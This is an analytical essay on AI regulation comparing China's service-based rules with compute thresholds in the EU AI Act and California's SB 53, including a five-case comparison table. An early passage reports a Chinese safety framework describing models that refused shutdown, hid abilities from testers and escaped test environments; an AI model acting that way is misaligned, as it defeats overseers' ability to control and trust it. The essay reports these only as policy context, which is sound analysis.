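The most detailed official treatment of advanced AI is a voluntary safety framework. TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, published its third version on 14 September 2026 under the CAC's guidance, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). Wen Yuheng, a law scholar interviewed in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), said the framework is not compulsory but regulators can use it as a yardstick when judging a company.

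TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) covers dangers that are not among the 31 risks in the standard for public chatbots. It describes models that refused to shut down, hid their abilities from testers, or broke out of a test environment into real outside systems. According to the preface, AI has begun to improve itself and people may lose the ability to predict or control where this leads. The framework includes guidelines for developing models as well as deploying them.

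The framework's second principle lists the application scenario, the level of intelligence and the scale of use as factors for grading risks. It doesn't mention compute, though its wording leaves room for regulators to add it. Training compute is meant to stand in for the level of intelligence, which a grader could try to measure directly. The framework discusses computing power only as infrastructure that attackers could sabotage or foreign governments could cut off. That may be part of the reason a compute threshold has had so little appeal in China, which is under chip export controls and mainly wants more compute.

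TC260 is also drafting a standard for grading the security of AI applications, China Briefing reported in July 2026. In May the CAC and other bodies issued guidelines on AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. Under the guidelines, developers should get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by an agent, and users should keep the final decision, The Straits Times reports.

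Work on a broader law may be picking up again. According to The Straits Times, Sun Xiaobo, the senior foreign ministry official for AI, told a United Nations meeting in August 2026 that China was accelerating its research into such legislation.

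## What each trigger catches and misses

If China writes a national AI law, its drafters will have to decide whether to keep the service trigger, add a compute threshold, or combine the two as the scholars' "critical AI" clause would. The reasoning behind each trigger is only partly sound.

### Starting from the service

The case for a service trigger is that AI harms people mainly through the products they use, that a product's reach matters more than its model's size, and that officials can see a service but not a training run.

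*China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* (Singer and Sheehan, 2026) describes a plausible case of harm through use. The mother of a Florida teenager who died by suicide filed a lawsuit alleging that a character on the chatbot service Character.ai had subtly encouraged his suicidal thoughts. Her allegation does not depend on the model being large. The parties have since settled.

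But some of the worst outcomes require no public service. A thief could copy an unreleased model, the developer's staff could use it for something dangerous, or it could escape control during testing. California's definition of catastrophic risk allows for such cases by covering a model's "development, storage, use, or deployment". China's generative AI rules don't apply until somebody offers a service to the public. Chinese companies' voluntary promises are also mostly tied to public release. Zhang and colleagues report that seventeen companies pledged in December 2024 to "conduct safety assessments before models and services are made public".

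Some Chinese rules beyond the service trigger, such as those on ethics review, extend into research, but they do not set out tests for dangerous capabilities in an unreleased model.

Reach is a good guide to harms that are common and fall on one person at a time. If a companion app seriously harms one user in 100,000, it harms 10 people when it has a million users and 300 when it has 30 million, whatever model it runs on. Reach is close to useless for rare and enormous harms, because a model that can help somebody build a biological weapon is dangerous even if only one user has that aim.

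Officials can open a chatbot, question it and look for its filing number, and app stores can reject an app that has none. Officials can't check a model this way if someone runs it on a private computer. They also see little of the private conversations on services they have approved. China's 2026 rules on AI companions therefore require providers to watch for users in danger and contact a guardian or emergency contact, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026).

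### Starting from compute

Supporters of compute thresholds argue that more training compute generally produces a more capable model, that developers know how much they used before release, and that only a few companies can afford the largest runs.

The link between compute and capability has drawn the most criticism. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) calls the existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Small models keep outperforming large ones, largely because of better data and training methods. For example, Aya 23 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms BLOOM, which has 176 billion. Hooker adds that no government has justified its choice of 10^25 or 10^26, and that problems such as toxic text and leaked personal data occur in models far below either threshold.

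The comparison of model sizes is weaker than it looks. Training compute depends on both the number of parameters and the amount of training data, so a small model trained on far more text may have used as much compute as a large one. A threshold also needs only the most capable models to be above it, even if some small models beat larger ones. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* replies to the critics that frontier language models have "consistently been those trained with the most compute", although that article dates from when GPT-4 was a leading model.

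Hooker's point about change over time is harder to answer. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research finding that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. If that rate has held since President Biden's order of October 2023, a capability that took 10^26 operations at the time of the order took about a seventeenth as many by December 2026, or roughly 6 × 10^24, which is below even the EU's threshold.

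Developers can also reduce training compute more deliberately, for example by distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) advise regulators to assume that this and similar techniques can cut training compute by up to a factor of 10.

Another method is to use more computation on each answer, for example by having the model reason at length or try many solutions. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more computation per answer can usually replace about 100 times more in training. On that estimate, a model trained with 10^24 operations could match one trained with 10^26. The extra computation would be too expensive for a chatbot with millions of users, but perhaps not for an attacker who needs one good answer. The estimate is rough because it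 comes from experiments designed for other purposes.

Legislators can't simply add this computation to the threshold because, as *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out, the total would then depend on how people use a model as well as on the model itself. The paper also notes that a model at GPT-4's level might not be able to make good use of 100,000 times more computation.

Regulators can add other criteria to a compute threshold. The EU has done this by letting the European Commission designate models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission must consider factors including test results, the model's autonomy, the tools it can use and the number of registered end-users. The law presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

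Officials can use this power to cover many of the models that the compute figure misses, but only if they know which ones to examine. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, expects the 10^25 figure to matter more in practice than the word "presumption" suggests, because it gives an overstretched regulator a definite cutoff. Caputo also expects more companies to produce leading models if progress stops depending on ever larger training runs.

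Heim and Koessler respond to Hooker with their idea of using compute as a first filter. This handles false alarms well, since a harmless model above the threshold can pass its evaluations and be exempted from further requirements. But it doesn't catch a dangerous model below the threshold, because nobody is obliged to evaluate it.

Developers can know a model's training compute before release, but outsiders often have to guess. In mid-2025 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, listed 33 models that had probably passed 10^25 operations and another 22 that it couldn't rule out. When a company publishes too little, Epoch AI estimates compute from test scores, and those estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For the Chinese model Qwen-2.5 72B, this method gave 1.5 × 10^25 operations, which is above the EU's threshold of 10^25, but the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, which is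 below it. This is more of a problem for journalists and researchers than for a regulator with the legal power to demand the real number.

The number of models above the line is also growing fast. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identifies Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model in its data above 10^26. It projects this many notable models above that figure:

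| Scenario | By the start of 2027 | By the start of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative: investment levels off | about 10 | 61 |
| Median: past trends continue | about 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive: investment booms and spreads | about 80 | 528 |

Maldonado objects in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that lawmakers meant the compute threshold to capture only a handful of systems. The objection is fair, but covering more models does not necessarily mean regulating more companies. Under SB 53, a developer with ten large models can use one risk framework for all of them, and the $500 million revenue test exempts small firms from the heaviest duties.

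Governments could update the compute threshold, but it isn't obvious whether they should raise it to keep the number of covered models small or lower it to account for more efficient training. In the EU, the Commission can change the threshold. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, starting by January 2027, but the legislature has to adopt them.

Hooker would replace the fixed compute threshold with one set at a percentile of the models released that year, and would combine compute with other measures in a risk index. Maldonado wants a US federal body to define frontier models by their capabilities. Both would track the frontier better, but developers could no longer be sure before a training run whether the law would apply to them. That certainty was one of the main reasons for using compute.

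### Five cases

The table shows how China's August 2023 generative AI rules, the AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models and California's SB 53 apply to five products. AGORA has the texts of the Chinese and Californian rules.

| Product | China's generative AI rules | EU AI Act | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model above 10^26 FLOP, used only in-house | Not covered (Article 2) | Unclear: Article 3 excludes research models before they reach the market, but Article 52 can require notification during training | Covered (§ 22757.11(h)); large developers have duties on internal use (§ 22757.12(a) and (d)) |
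| Companion chatbot on a small model, tens of millions of users | Covered (Article 2); probably needs an assessment and filing (Article 17) | Below the threshold in Article 51(2); designation possible under Article 51(1)(b) if the model is general-purpose | Not covered (§ 22757.11(i)) |
| Open-weight model below 10^25 FLOP, download only | Unclear whether a download is a "service" (Articles 2 and 22) | Basic duties if general-purpose, reduced for open-source models (Article 53); designation possible | Not covered (§ 22757.11(i)) |
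| Small model distilled from a very large one | Covered if the public can use it as a service (Article 2); data and foundation models need lawful sources (Article 7) | Unclear how much of the original model's compute counts towards Article 51(2) | Unclear, probably not covered (§ 22757.11(i)(2)) |
| Video recommendation feed | Not covered, since it generates nothing (Article 22); the 2022 recommendation rules apply | Not a general-purpose model (Article 3) | Not a foundation model (§ 22757.11(f)) |

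SB 53 deals best with models kept in-house. A large developer must explain how it manages the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, and how it protects unreleased models from theft. A developer with revenue below $500 million has neither duty. It must still report critical safety incidents, but under AGORA's text the theft of a model counts as one only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If a very powerful model were stolen from a small developer, SB 53 would therefore not require the developer to tell the state until the theft injured or killed someone.

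The definition of a general-purpose AI model quoted in the European Union's *Annex XIII Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models* excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they are placed on the market. A developer that plans a release may still have to notify the Commission during training. It is much less clear how the rules apply to a finished model that the developer uses in-house to run its business and never plans to release.

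The result reverses for the companion chatbot. China's generative AI rules apply at any size, and the 2026 companion rules add a safety assessment before launch and another once the service becomes popular. In the EU, the model may well count as general-purpose, since training even an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes 7 × 10^23 operations, which is above the Commission's threshold of 10^23. The Commission could then consider the chatbot's millions of users, but the law doesn't specify how many end-users would be enough.

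SB 53 doesn't apply to this chatbot, but another California law, SB 243, does. SB 243, which Governor Newsom signed in October 2025, requires companion chatbots to remind users that they are talking to a machine and to refer people at risk of suicide to help. California therefore uses a service trigger too.

A download-only model is the hardest case for all three triggers. China's definition of a provider includes those who offer services through an interface "or other means" (Library of Congress, 2023). A regulator could stretch that to cover downloads, but a file is not obviously a service. The rules would certainly cover a company that builds a public chatbot on the file. In the EU, designation would be awkward because the criteria include the number of registered users, and people can often download a model without registering.

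When applied to distilled models, the laws' wording does not match their apparent purpose. Under Commission guidelines, the original model's compute counts in deciding whether a distilled model is general-purpose, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). Applying the same method to the 10^25 threshold would bring many small models under the heavier duties. But the guidelines are not binding, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* states, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

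SB 53 counts "material modifications" to an earlier model, which may not include training a new model on the earlier one's outputs. Maldonado reports that New York's law originally named distilled models, but that the state removed the reference in March 2026 and adopted California's wording. If a different company trains the small model, that company may never become a frontier developer.

The video feed may reach more people than the other four products combined, but neither a compute threshold nor a rule on generative AI covers it. China and the EU both regulate feeds under separate rules, which in the EU are in the Digital Services Act.

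### Has either approach worked?

There is no good evidence that either trigger has reduced harm. The laws with compute thresholds are too new to have produced any. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, and the EU's full enforcement powers over general-purpose models began in August 2026, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. From 2027 California will publish yearly summaries of the incidents that developers report, but there will be no earlier figures to compare them with.

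China's rules have been in force longer, but its published figures count filings, penalties and withdrawn products. They don't show whether fewer people were defrauded or harmed. The companion rules had a visible effect in July 2026, when Doubao and Qwen shut down user-built AI characters, but it is unknown whether the characters' users are better off or moved to other apps. Writing before those rules took effect, Singer and Sheehan judged that neither China's detailed instructions to companies nor California's reliance on lawsuits had "been tested at scale".

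The evidence on whether the rules slow developers is slightly better. Singer and Sheehan think Chinese AI companies face perhaps the heaviest compliance burden in the world, yet those companies have caught up quickly. The burden has therefore not been crippling, but it may still have slowed them, and US limits on chip exports make the effect of the rules hard to isolate. Officials have spent three years streamlining the process, which suggests they thought it was slowing companies down.

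Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* predicts that developers will use less compute to avoid scrutiny. That would be hard to detect because many companies keep their compute figures secret and all of them want to save compute anyway. Heim and Koessler regard efficiency gains as ordinary technical progress, not evasion. Epoch AI's counts don't suggest that the thresholds have stopped companies from training larger models.

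### Can the structure be separated from the censorship?

Sheehan accepts that controlling information is a central goal of all three Chinese regulations, but argues that other countries can still learn from their structure. Disclosure requirements, model audits and technical performance standards can serve "authoritarian controls on speech" or "democratic oversight of automated decisionmaking". A government that rejects the content of a Chinese rule can still learn from it whether a requirement is technically feasible.

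California's SB 243 and China's companion rules both require reminders to take a break, after three hours of use in California and two in China. Zhang and colleagues propose keeping China's pre-release assessments and adding tests for catastrophic risks. In principle, an assessor could replace a set of political questions with one about biological weapons without changing the filing procedure.

China's rules are worth studying because companies change their products to comply with them. Sheehan also describes the opposing view, that the rules are meaningless because the party can ignore them whenever it likes. A better objection is that censorship shaped the rules' structure as well as their content. Whether a company must file depends on a test of its service's influence over public opinion. Identity checks make users traceable, and the vague wording works partly because a company that guesses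 wrong can lose its service. In a country with strong protection for speech, courts might well strike down a requirement to get a chatbot's answers approved before launch.

The testing method may not transfer easily either. An assessor can judge whether a chatbot gives forbidden answers by sampling a few thousand of its responses. Testing whether a model could help with a cyberattack takes skilled people who try hard to make it succeed, and a pass mark of 90% would make no sense for that kind of test.

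Another government could therefore borrow some parts much more easily than others. Labels on generated content and a public register of algorithms need no political test. A count of users could replace the public-opinion test, as it partly does in the companion rules. Approval before launch is the hardest part to separate from a political test, because the government would still have to decide who writes the questions and whether a company can challenge a refusal in court.
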